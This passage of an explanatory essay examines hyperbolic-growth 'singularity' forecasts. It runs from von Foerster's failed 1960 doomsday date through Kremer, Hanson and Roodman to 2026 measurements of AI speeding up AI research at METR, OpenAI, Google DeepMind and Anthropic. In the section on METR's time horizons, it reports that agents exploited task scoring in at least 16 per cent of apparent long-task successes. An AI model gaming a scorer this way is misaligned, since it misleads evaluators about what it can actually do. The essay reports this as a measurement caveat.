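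The table compares the formula's value at the start of each year with actual population. The actual figures up to 1990 are Kremer's, and the later ones are rounded United Nations estimates.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.9 |
| 2025 | 96 | 8.2 |

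By the start of 2025, the formula gave a population nearly twelve times the actual one. The formula rises so steeply by then that its result changes substantially within the year. The figure of 131 billion for 2025 in NDTV's *The World Was Supposed To End Today* (2026) is the value for the middle of the year.

### When and why the curve failed

The formula predicted population well for thirty years. IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) reports that it came closer than many demographers' projections in the 1970s and 1980s. Most accounts date its failure to about 1993, when population fell behind it for good. The mathematician Brad Willms puts the change slightly later, noting in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that population was still ahead of the formula in 1994, halfway to the date.

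The failure is visible much earlier in the growth rates. In Kremer's data, population grew by 2.0 per cent a year in the 1960s, 1.9 per cent in the 1970s and 1.8 per cent in the 1980s, whereas the formula predicted 1.6, 1.9 and 2.4 per cent. Growth had stopped accelerating by the 1970s, but the population was by then about 12 per cent larger than the formula predicted, and that excess took two decades to disappear. For most of that time, anyone who checked only the total would have thought the forecast was still on course.

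Growth slowed because people had fewer children. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, gives the United Nations figures: women had an average of 4.97 children in the early 1950s and 2.47 in the late 2010s. Malthus's assumption, the first half of Kremer's derivation, no longer held, because more output no longer brought more people. Kremer explained the change by assuming that population takes time to catch up with technology. When technology improves fast enough, income rises above subsistence before population catches up, and above a certain income, families choose to have fewer children. One common explanation is that better technology makes education more valuable, so parents spend more on each child and have fewer.

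Kremer published his model in 1993, when the slowdown was already visible, so it explains the end of the acceleration but did not predict it. Still, the model shows that hyperbolic growth can end without famine or overcrowding, since population fell below the curve while the world was getting richer.

Critics had attacked the formula from the start, partly on biological grounds. The demographer Harold Dorn wrote in *Science* in 1962 that the forecast would set a record "for the short length of time required to demonstrate its unreliability", as reported in The Week's *Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday* (2026). Other demographers pointed out that a population can't double in less than the nine months of a pregnancy. This limit rules out an infinite population, but it would have allowed nearly all of the predicted growth that did not happen, because the formula's doubling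 time drops below nine months only in 2025, when it gives about 120 billion people.

### How people discussed the date when it came

Von Foerster's intentions were unclear even in 1960. *Science News* headlined its report *Humanity to Annihilate Itself on Nov. 13, 2026* (1960), while other commentators took the paper as a joke about population fears. The historian Alan MacEachern, who went through von Foerster's papers for *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, found that von Foerster, a trained magician, never explained what he had intended. In an early plan, humanity would "choke" to death on that date, but the team later decided that people would "be squeezed" instead. MacEachern also sees serious cybernetic reasoning in the paper: if people overcome natural limits so well that famine or disease can't stop population growth, they have to regulate their own numbers.

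The paper forecast that population would approach infinity if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years, and von Foerster and his students urged people to prevent this by cutting the birth rate by about half. The global birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960. The paper probably had little to do with the decline, since families had plenty of other reasons to have fewer children.

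In Vienna, researchers marked the day with a "Doomsday Conference" on topics ranging from antibiotic resistance to superintelligent computers. According to Hindustan Times, many attendees laughed at the old forecast, but they also debated whether warnings of catastrophe help prevent it. Warnings about acid rain and the ozone layer had led governments to act. Some feared that warnings about AI would have the opposite effect, because frightening predictions about a technology also advertise its power and attract investment. Luke Kemp, who studies existential risk, worried less about machines escaping human control than about AI making surveillance and inequality worse.

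Cuthbertson (2026) noted in *A 1960 study predicted the world will end today. Here's why* that the United Nations now expects population to peak at about 10.3 billion in 2084, and that some economists see low fertility as a bigger danger than population growth.

Some reports misdescribed the formula. UA.News' *November 13 marked the date of humanity's collapse predicted by von Foerster* (2026) called it an exponential model, but an exponential could not have produced the date. A forecast that assumed population would keep growing at the 1960s rate of 2 per cent a year would have given about 11 billion for 2025, which is about a third too high. That is a fairly ordinary error for a forecast made 65 years ahead. The formula, a hyperbola, was wrong by a factor of twelve because it assumed that the growth rate would keep rising.

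The missed date is therefore strong evidence against trusting a singular year just because its curve fits the data well. Von Foerster had two thousand years of data, a plausible mechanism and a stated margin of error. The margin showed how precisely the data fixed the date if the same process continued. It could not account for the chance that the process would change. Even with the latest date within the margin, 2032, the formula gives about 25 billion people for 2025 if its other constants stay the same.

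The failure does not show that the earlier acceleration was an illusion or that growth was close to a physical limit. People who still take the hyperbola seriously therefore argue that if the acceleration stopped because more output no longer led to more people, it could restart if something else turned output into inventors.

### Kremer's evidence that the loop was real

Kremer tested the idea on population estimates going back a million years. If the model is right, the growth rate should be proportional to population, and until the 1970s it roughly was. The growth rate rose by about half a percentage point with each additional billion people. If this pattern had continued, the population of 3 billion in 1960 would have reached infinity around 2023, close to von Foerster's date. The acceleration also began long before modern industry. Population grew by about 0.04 per cent a year between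 10,000 BC and the year 1, and about twice as fast over the next sixteen centuries.

Estimates of ancient populations are rough, and those for dates before 200 BC come from archaeology, not censuses. Kremer argued that random errors would tend to hide the relationship rather than create it. If an estimate for some year is too low, growth after that year looks too fast, so small populations seem to grow quickly, the opposite of what the model predicts.

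His more original test compared regions that had lost contact with one another. When the ice age ended, around 10,000 BC, rising seas separated the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and little Flinders Island. If more people produce more ideas, the larger regions should have developed more advanced technology. By about 1500, the Old World had roughly 4.9 people per square kilometre and the most advanced technology. The Americas, with 0.36 people per square kilometre, had cities and elaborate calendars. Australia, with 0.026, was populated by hunter-gatherers. Tasmania's people lacked even the boomerang and bone needles, and the last inhabitants of Flinders Island had died out thousands of years before. If size had no effect, the chance of all five regions ranking in this order would be 1 in 120.

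This is good evidence that population size affected technology, though there are only five cases, and the regions also differed in climate, crops and animals. The exact equation fits the data less well. To match the density of the Old World in 1500, Kremer needed a value of c about six times the one from his population data, and even then the model predicted only 0.056 people per square kilometre in the Americas, less than a sixth of the actual figure. He could close part of the gap by assuming a larger starting population and treating sub-Saharan Africa as a separate region. The test therefore supports the direction of the effect much better than a formula precise enough to date anything.

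### Hanson's sequence of growth modes

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, doubted that history was a single smooth curve. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, looked at world output over two million years and treated it as a series of exponential "modes", each with its own doubling time. This is his preferred version:

| Mode | Doubling time of output | When it became dominant |
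|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BC |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

Hanson's curve missed the data by 1.7 per cent on average, while the best hyperbola missed by 10 per cent and reached infinity in 2004. Some of the better fit is due to his curve having more adjustable parameters. Each of its modes is an ordinary exponential, so the curve never reaches infinity, but it does predict a jump in the growth rate. Each mode grew more than a hundred times as fast as the one before, and if the next jump is similar, output would start to double every week or two.

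Hanson dated the jump in several ways. If the industrial mode multiplies output by as much as hunting or farming did, the next mode should have arrived in 1976 or 1996. When he counted only growth while a mode dominates, he got 2067 or 2075. He had at most three earlier transitions to learn from, including one from the growth of animal brains, so the spread in dates is unsurprising. By the paper's December 2000 version, Hanson (2000) wrote only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within the next century.

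A simpler version of the model, which adds up four exponentials, was fitted only to data up to 1900 and predicted that output would grow 35-fold over the twentieth century. It grew 37-fold. The preferred version predicted 22-fold growth, and it has done worse since. It implies that output around 2020 should double every twelve or thirteen years, a rate halfway between those of the farming and industrial eras. By Roodman's figures, the last doubling took 19 years, from 2000 to 2019.

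### Roodman's model and its median of 2047

The most careful version of the hyperbolic argument is by David Roodman, who wrote his 2020 paper for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He wanted to know what long-run history alone would suggest about future growth, and how uncertain the answer would be. Earlier studies had fitted a smooth curve and treated any departure from it as error. In Roodman's model, chance events such as a plague or a lucky invention change the level of output, and all later growth starts from that new level. Roughly, with Y for world output:

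growth rate = sY^B + δ + a random shock

The term δ is usually negative and covers decay, such as when people forget skills or buildings wear out. B, the scale effect, determines how strongly growth depends on the size of the economy. If B were zero, growth would be exponential apart from the shocks. Using data since 10,000 BC, Roodman estimated B at 0.55, so a tenfold rise in output makes the first term about 3.5 times as large. He then simulated thousands of futures from 2019. Output reached infinity in nearly all of them, and in half of them it did so by 2047.

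The median depends on the data:

| Data | Median year of infinite value |
|---|---|
| World output since 10,000 BC (preferred) | 2047 |
| World output since 1,000,000 BC | 2041 |
| The same, with yearly figures after 1950 | 2060 |
| Preferred series, stopping in 2000 | 2031 |
| World population since 10,000 BC | 2175 |

The last nineteen years of the preferred series do the most damage to the forecast. With data up to 2000, the model gives a median date of 2031, but with data up to 2019 it gives 2047. The date moved back because output grew too slowly. On a hyperbola, the growth rate equals 1 divided by the product of B and the years left, so output would have needed to be growing by about 6.5 per cent a year in 2019 to reach infinity in 2047. It had grown by about 3.7 per cent a year since 2000. Roodman himself reports that since 1960 growth has fallen further and further below what the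 model predicts.

The output data also depend partly on the population data. Nobody recorded world output in 5000 BC, so DeLong (1998), whose series Hanson used, built his early figures from Kremer's population figures and an estimate of income per person, which stayed near subsistence for most of history. Roodman notes that population accounts for most of the growth in output until recently. Fitting a model to ancient output therefore largely repeats the test on ancient population. When Roodman fitted his model to income per person alone, it did badly, and the typical simulated history exploded before 6600 BC.

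Roodman does not expect infinite output. Of a possible explosion he wrote, in a passage that Vox quoted, "It wouldn't reach infinity, but it could be big." His equation leaves out the limited flow of energy from the sun and the Earth's interior, and how people would change their saving and spending if growth took off. When he let economic activity use up natural resources in one simulation, output shot up and then collapsed to zero. He concluded that the long-run economy is less stable than two centuries of steady growth suggest, and could speed up greatly or break down.

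His theoretical argument is stronger than his date. Standard economic models produce steady growth because their designers assume that something outside the economy, such as population or technology, grows at a steady rate. Once output feeds back into every input, growth in such models tends either to keep accelerating or to die out. With his illustrative figures, this holds even if each doubling of technology makes further progress several hundred times harder. The American data that Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues used to measure falling research productivity imply that each doubling makes further progress about eight times harder. So falling research productivity does not by itself rule out acceleration, provided that more output still leads to more researchers.

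### Whether AI could restore the feedback

That condition has not held since about 1960. In *1960: The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2019) argued that machines made up for some of the lost population growth by raising output, but could not turn wealth into researchers. AI might do so, because a society that can pay for computers to do research no longer has to wait for children to be born and educated.

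Kremer's model makes the claim fairly precise. In a Malthusian economy, the number of people is output divided by the cost of keeping one person alive. If an AI system could do everything a worker or inventor does, at a running cost of m a year, and society spent a fixed share of output on such systems, their number would be that share of output divided by m. The relation is the same, with m in place of the cost of subsistence, so growth would again be hyperbolic. The number of systems could also respond to output much faster than population does, since a new computer takes months to build and a new scientist takes more than twenty years to raise. Cheaper computing would lower m and speed up growth further.

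Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, developed this into a long analysis, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), which defined explosive growth as a rise in world output of more than 30 per cent a year, enough to double it in under three years. He tried to reconcile the acceleration of growth over ten thousand years with the steady growth of income per person in the richest countries over the last 150. The loop and its breakdown can account for both. When ideas get harder to find, a steadily growing population of researchers produces steady growth, and only a population that grows with output produces acceleration. A post about Roodman's paper, *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, makes the same point and adds that, under the model, growth has even odds of reaching 30 per cent by 2043. On this reading, the steady growth of the last 150 years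 is weak evidence about an economy in which AI does the research.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the events of 13 November 2026 settled the matter. But it loses most of what made the hyperbola attractive as a forecast. Von Foerster could derive a year from population figures because the loop was already running. If AI has to restart the loop, the timing depends on when machines can replace researchers, which can't be worked out from records of ancient populations or output. Roodman's date of 2047 doesn't account for this either, since his model assumes that the loop never broke.

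AI would also have to replace people in research almost completely. If it did most research tasks but people still had to run the experiments or approve the results, the number of people would continue to limit growth. Many economists raise this objection. Fertility fell without a shortage causing it, and investment in AI could likewise slow without reaching a physical limit, for example because of a political decision or because people preferred to spend the gains.

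Productivity growth has so far not begun to accelerate again. In *Is Growth Additive?*, Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) found strong evidence across countries and periods that total factor productivity rises by roughly constant amounts, not constant percentages. Total factor productivity is the part of output that the quantities of labour and capital do not explain. Its growth is therefore slower than exponential, and the percentage rate falls over time. The data come from economies in which people did nearly all the research, so the result can't show what would happen if machines took it over. But productivity growth has not been accelerating lately, so AI would have to start an acceleration rather than add to an existing one.

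## AI that improves AI: the forecast as it stands in 2026

The best current case for a singularity rests on measurements of AI itself. AI systems can now complete software tasks that take a skilled person days, the length of those tasks is growing exponentially, and the companies that build the systems use them to develop the next ones. If each generation speeds up work on its successor by enough, this would lead to the intelligence explosion that Good described in 1965. Nearly everyone in the field accepts that AI now helps to build AI, but they disagree about how much it speeds up progress and whether that speedup will keep growing.

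### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known measure comes from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes with a given success rate, usually 50 per cent, where "length" means how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the method, which runs roughly as follows:

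1. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do each task as fast as they can. The geometric mean of the successful times is the task's length. For some tasks METR has to rely on expert estimates instead.
2. An AI agent, which is a model with tools and a program that lets it work in many steps, tries each of more than a hundred tasks six times. Software scores the attempts, and reviewers check suspicious ones for cheating.
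3. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the length of the task.

One way to write the curve is p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^b), where p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50 per cent horizon. The chance is 80 per cent when (t/h)^b = 1/4, so if b is 1, the 80 per cent horizon is a quarter of the 50 per cent horizon. A smaller b widens the gap. This is a logistic curve, like the S-curve of growth, but it describes one model's success on tasks of different lengths and implies no ceiling on progress over time.

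A 50 per cent horizon is an average over tasks that vary widely in difficulty for an agent. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper, found that the 50 per cent horizon had doubled about every seven months for six years. It has since doubled faster. The first four horizons in the table come from METR's chart, as given by Lee (2026) in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. The last comes from METR's update of November 2026, as reported by Faisal (2026) in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, and is based on a 40-hour working week.

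| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Doubling time since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | 6.3 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | 3.7 months |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 3.0 months |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a working week | about 4 months |

Faisal gives the current doubling time as about 3.6 months, which multiplies the horizon by ten every year. Progress clearly sped up after 2024. The table does not show it speeding up with every doubling since then, but the figures are too rough to rule that out. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, leaving little evidence of its upper limit. Depending on the true value within that range, the horizon took anywhere from six weeks to eight months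 to double between GPT-5 and Opus 4.6. METR warned in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, and the November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks. The rest of its title accurately describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

METR also compared growth curves on its data up to March 2025 and found that an exponential fitted much better than a hyperbola. It saw no slowing that would justify an S-curve, though early data could hardly have revealed one. The post *METR Time Horizons* predicts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. It attributes part of the recent pace to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. Companies could raise spending on it very quickly only while it was a small part of their budgets. The latest doubling time shows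 no sign of a slowdown yet.

### What the time horizon leaves out

METR's time horizon is based on how long tasks take people, not how long an agent can work alone, and a horizon of eight hours does not mean that AI can do a day of anyone's job. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and each has a clear goal that a computer can check. The people METR times have little prior knowledge of the project, like a new employee or a freelancer, and someone who knows it well may finish far sooner. Agents do worse when the work is messier, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic test.

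Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that METR's reviewers rejected at least 16 per cent of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours because the agent had exploited the scoring.

In *The latest AI scaling graph* (2025), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected to the basic idea of ranking problems by how long people take to solve them and then rating a machine by the length of those it solves half the time. A task can take a person all day because it is intricate or only because it involves a lot of typing. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* added that METR had timed a small, unrepresentative group of people on contrived tasks, in which nobody has to cooperate with others and mistakes rarely have consequences.

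These are good reasons not to read a horizon as a length of ordinary work, but weaker reasons to doubt the trend. METR argued in its original paper that the forecast holds even if every measurement is ten times too high. A factor of ten is 3.3 doublings, so at the current pace an error of that size would delay reaching any given horizon by only about a year. This argument is wrong only if the gap between test tasks and real work is widening.

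The latest tests of real work suggest that agents will not replace researchers immediately. Faisal reports that no model met the required standard in METR's November tests of work that depends on judgement. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's daily work. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch's own index of AI capability.

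### When feedback runs away and when it fades

A rising time horizon is not yet a feedback loop. In a loop, better AI shortens the wait for AI that is better still. Let r be the time that each doubling of capability takes, divided by the time the previous one took. In Chalmers's example of programs that design faster computers for themselves, r is one half. If the first doubling takes time T and r is less than 1, all the doublings together take

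T(1 + r + r² + r³ + …) = T/(1 − r).

With r = 0.7, infinitely many doublings would take a total of about 3.3 times T, the length of the first doubling. With r = 1, growth is an ordinary exponential. With r = 1.3, AI still improves AI and capability still grows without limit, but each doubling takes longer than the last. The table shows the years elapsed if the first doubling takes one year.

| Doublings completed | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 1.3 |
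|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 2.2 | 3 | 4.0 |
| 5 | 2.8 | 5 | 9.0 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 10 | 42.6 |
| infinitely many | 3.3 | never | never |

Each doubling of capability makes research s times as fast, but it also uses up the easier improvements, so the next doubling takes d times as much work. Then r = d/s. If research goes twice as fast after each doubling (s = 2), r is 0.7 when the next doubling takes 1.4 times as much work, and 1.3 when it takes 2.6 times as much. Roodman derived a d of about eight for the American economy as a whole. With s still at 2, that would give r = 4 and a loop that faded quickly. AI software may well be easier to improve than the whole economy, but nobody can assume that d is small.

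Computing power affects s. Researchers need chips to test their ideas, so if a company added a thousand automated researchers but no chips, most of those researchers would be waiting their turn. More chips require money and factories, which better software does not immediately provide.

Some steps also take a fixed time. Suppose that a doubling takes twelve months, and that three of those months go on a training run that nobody can shorten. If AI made all the other work instantaneous, a doubling would still take three months. As the other nine months shrink, r climbs back towards 1, and growth settles into a faster exponential, which does not reach infinity at any date. Capability would still multiply by sixteen every year, which might be enough to transform human life, so a fixed step is a weaker objection to the forecast than to the mathematical singularity.

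Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to estimate how much the slower parts of research hold back the rest. He used a report from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If work other than coding had taken half of their time, and every project needed a fixed amount of both, even instant coding could only have doubled the output of code. The eightfold rise suggests that the other work is not such a strict limit. Kwa (2026) concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled what a researcher gets done. Some of his colleagues disagree, and his calculation assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, which is doubtful when code takes almost no effort to write.

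METR also ran a direct test using the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest in which volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that people had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes in 82 steps, at an estimated cost of $2,500 for each further 1 per cent. METR then let six AI models try to improve on a recent record, with up to $10,000 for each run. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress. The newer GPT-5.5 improved on the record by about 1 per cent, and Opus 4.8 by about 1.5 per cent. The test is hard because people had already found the easy improvements, but a feedback loop would also have to keep working after the easy improvements were gone. The models that came out in the autumn of 2026 might do better.

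### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind found

OpenAI's November report, *Research acceleration* (2026), gives the most detailed published figures on AI research done by AI. It reports that agents working alone completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Success depended heavily on the kind of work. Agents completed 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35 per cent of those that involved launching one, and 25 per cent of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve finished models to users.

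OpenAI's researchers find the agents useful. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, at list prices. In a survey, the median answer was that a team would give up 40 per cent of its staff for three months to keep its agents. But Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) notes that researchers may have changed which tasks they give the agents, so the success rates may exaggerate the improvement.

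People still supply most of the ideas. Infobae reports that OpenAI's pretraining researchers, who handle the first and largest stage of training, credited people with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they said they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited the agent with key insights. Researchers who worked on later training and on safety monitoring still credited people with all the main ideas. One researcher had no confidence that people would keep this advantage for long.

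AI labour has grown much faster than the pace of progress. Agents did the equivalent of 0.5 working days per researcher per day in May and 5.7 in October, an elevenfold increase. Yet a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), says OpenAI's capability score has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Epoch AI's figure for the leading models since late 2024 is 14 points a year. Both use versions of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. OpenAI's rate is about 17 per cent higher, though some of the difference may come from the different versions and periods. An average that starts in August 2025 would also understate any acceleration that began with the latest agents. Even so, the extra labour has produced at most a modest measured gain. OpenAI gave two possible reasons in September,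 according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026): computing power could run short, and tasks that are hard to automate could take up a growing share of researchers' time.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam uses these company figures to make a broader case against the forecasts. He estimates that agents succeed 80 per cent of the time on real research tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after allowing for ambiguous or impossible assignments, and about nine minutes at Google. The task lengths projected from METR's benchmark are 33 and 41 times as long. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or a year and a half at the current pace, so if the gap stayed constant, it would only delay the forecast progress. Part of the gap also arises because METR bases its task lengths on the times of slower people. Naam's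 more serious claim is that the gap is widening, because the 80 per cent task length at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend.

OpenAI's published success rates partly support this. A METR-style curve through the two March figures, with each range of task lengths placed at its logarithmic midpoint, gives a 50 per cent horizon of about 50 minutes. The October figures give about two and a quarter hours, a doubling every five months. The 80 per cent horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to about 16, but these 80 per cent estimates are shaky because they extend the curve well beyond the task lengths it is fitted to. If they are roughly right, agents have become much better at long tasks without becoming much more dependable on short ones. Forecasters who look at the 50 per cent horizon and sceptics who look at the 80 per cent horizon could then both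 be describing the data correctly. Dependability matters a good deal for the feedback loop, since somebody has to check the work of an agent that often fails.

Google DeepMind looked for a speed-up in its own research and did not find a significant one. In October 2026, as Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*, the company wrote that its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate although AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. The Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which the company credited to more computing power and organisational investment. But at the end of November, The News International reported an interview in which Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the recent gains. His general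 remark is weaker evidence than the October measurements, and he may have been talking about newer work, or about help that was real but had not changed the overall pace.

### The doubling of pace at Anthropic

The evidence that has changed forecasters' views most comes from Anthropic, which let METR staff examine its internal data for eleven weeks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the findings. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, although a figure of 1.3 or 3 would not have been surprising. On Anthropic's version of the capability index, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the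 acceleration. If so, Anthropic would have progressed at only about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help.

METR was confident that training compute was not the cause, since it had not been growing faster than before. The timing also fits AI being the cause. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (recursive self-improvement), Rodriguez points out that the change began at about the time Claude became able to write code unaided for hours. By August 2026, according to Anthropic's own figures, Claude was doing about a quarter of the company's research work from start to finish under human supervision, compared with almost none earlier in the year.

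The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, in informal polls, staff using Anthropic's best internal model rated themselves about twelve times as productive as they would be without AI. METR rightly treated these answers as very weak evidence, because its own trial in early 2025 had found that experienced open-source developers took 20 per cent longer over their tasks when they used AI. The tools have improved greatly since, but METR (2026) could not get a reliable new figure, partly because many developers now refuse to take part if they might have to work without AI.

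Toby Ord thinks the acceleration at Anthropic is probably smaller. Claude Mythos, one of the models on the chart, came from a much larger training run than its predecessors, and such runs tend to bring a one-off jump in ability. Allowing for this, Ord estimated a speed-up of about 1.4 times. METR also got 1.4 when it included models from every developer, which could mean that Anthropic had partly been catching up with its rivals. According to Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. That can be true even if training compute did not grow any faster, since companies also spend on staff, data and experiments.

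The index may also be a flawed measure. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's own warnings that the index covers work that is easy to check, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look more impressive than it is.

The forecasters have answers to some of these objections. Buck Shlegeris, who researches AI safety, replied to Ord that the benchmark scores were only the part of METR's evidence that it could publish, and not the main reason for its conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. METR repeated its analysis with other statistical methods and sets of benchmarks, and most versions still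 gave a figure near two, though the full range was 1.1 to 2.9. The index could also be too low. Rodriguez notes that AI's scores on mathematics benchmarks have not risen much faster, even though AI has begun to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

Shlegeris's reply is fair to METR, but outsiders have to trust a judgement they cannot check. The public evidence supports a speed-up of between about 1.4 and 2 times at one company, but it is much weaker evidence about r. A one-time rise in speed produces a steeper straight line on a logarithmic chart, whereas in a runaway the line would keep getting steeper. METR thought the speed-up might be growing, and it saw no shortage of computing power, data or ideas that would stop progress over the next twelve months. It had little confidence in that conclusion, because its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several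 times during the assessment.

Anthropic had set a threshold of two years of AI progress in one year. In its August risk report, it put the acceleration below that, while METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from the company's private data. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic has since said, in its filing to sell shares to the public, that it has passed the threshold, a judgment based partly on what it expects from its next models.

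### How the forecasts changed

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, bases its forecasts largely on METR's time horizons. The first milestone it forecasts is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group estimates the time horizon such a system would need, converts that into "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for better algorithms), and projects when developers will reach it. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its forecasters, moved his median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to the middle of 2028.

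The group moved much further in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026. All the forecasters in the update now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, even the forecaster who expected it soonest had put the chance of its arriving before 2029 at only 50 per cent. They now see a 35 to 65 per cent chance that, before 2028, AI will outdo top experts at virtually every task. Their main new evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one lab.

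Other forecasters reacted similarly to METR's findings at Anthropic. According to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ryan Greenblatt, who studies the risks of advanced AI, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Greenblatt said the report made him think superintelligence within one or two years was much more likely.

The update is reasonable for anyone who thought a twofold speed-up unlikely this early and now believes it has happened. The 2027 forecast also depends on the speed-up continuing to grow, and so on r. The evidence for continued growth is thin and mixed. OpenAI's score has risen only a little faster than the industry trend, Google DeepMind measured no significant change, and METR's time horizons still look close to exponential. A forecaster can reply that AI-driven acceleration would appear first inside the company with the strongest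 unreleased models, and only later in public data. That is plausible, but it makes the forecast hard for outsiders to test before its date arrives.

Experts outside this circle expect much slower progress. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, economists, people in industry and superforecasters (people with a proven record in forecasting tournaments). Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a round held in April and May. The survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms 90 per cent of professionals on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert thought it 80 per cent likely that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the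 median date was 2050, or 2047 among superforecasters. This demanding definition covers every mainly non-physical occupation, whereas the AI Futures Project's 2027 date concerns AI research alone, so the gap between the dates overstates how much the forecasters disagree. The panel also answered before METR published its findings on Anthropic.

The panel has underestimated progress in the skills most relevant to AI research. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey on AI research, held in November and December 2025, the median expert expected the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, to be 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33 per cent soon after the survey closed, though the set had only fifteen problems,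 of which it solved five. The spring panel was also too cautious about METR's 80 per cent horizon. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, but METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Claude Mythos before the survey closed.

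## The objection that nobody has said what would count

The AI Futures Project and the Forecasting Research Institute both defined the events they put dates on. In 2026 several of the best-known people in AI made a larger claim, that the singularity had begun or was close, but gave no usable definition of it. Sceptics object that nobody can check such a claim because nobody has said what would make it true.

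### The claims of 2025 and 2026

Sam Altman of OpenAI said on a podcast released on 25 July 2026, "We are now, like, in the singularity". ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) gives its own definition of the term, as the point at which AI can improve itself and set off progress that people may struggle to control. According to the Indian Express, Altman said that AI had been advancing exponentially and that there had been no single tipping point.

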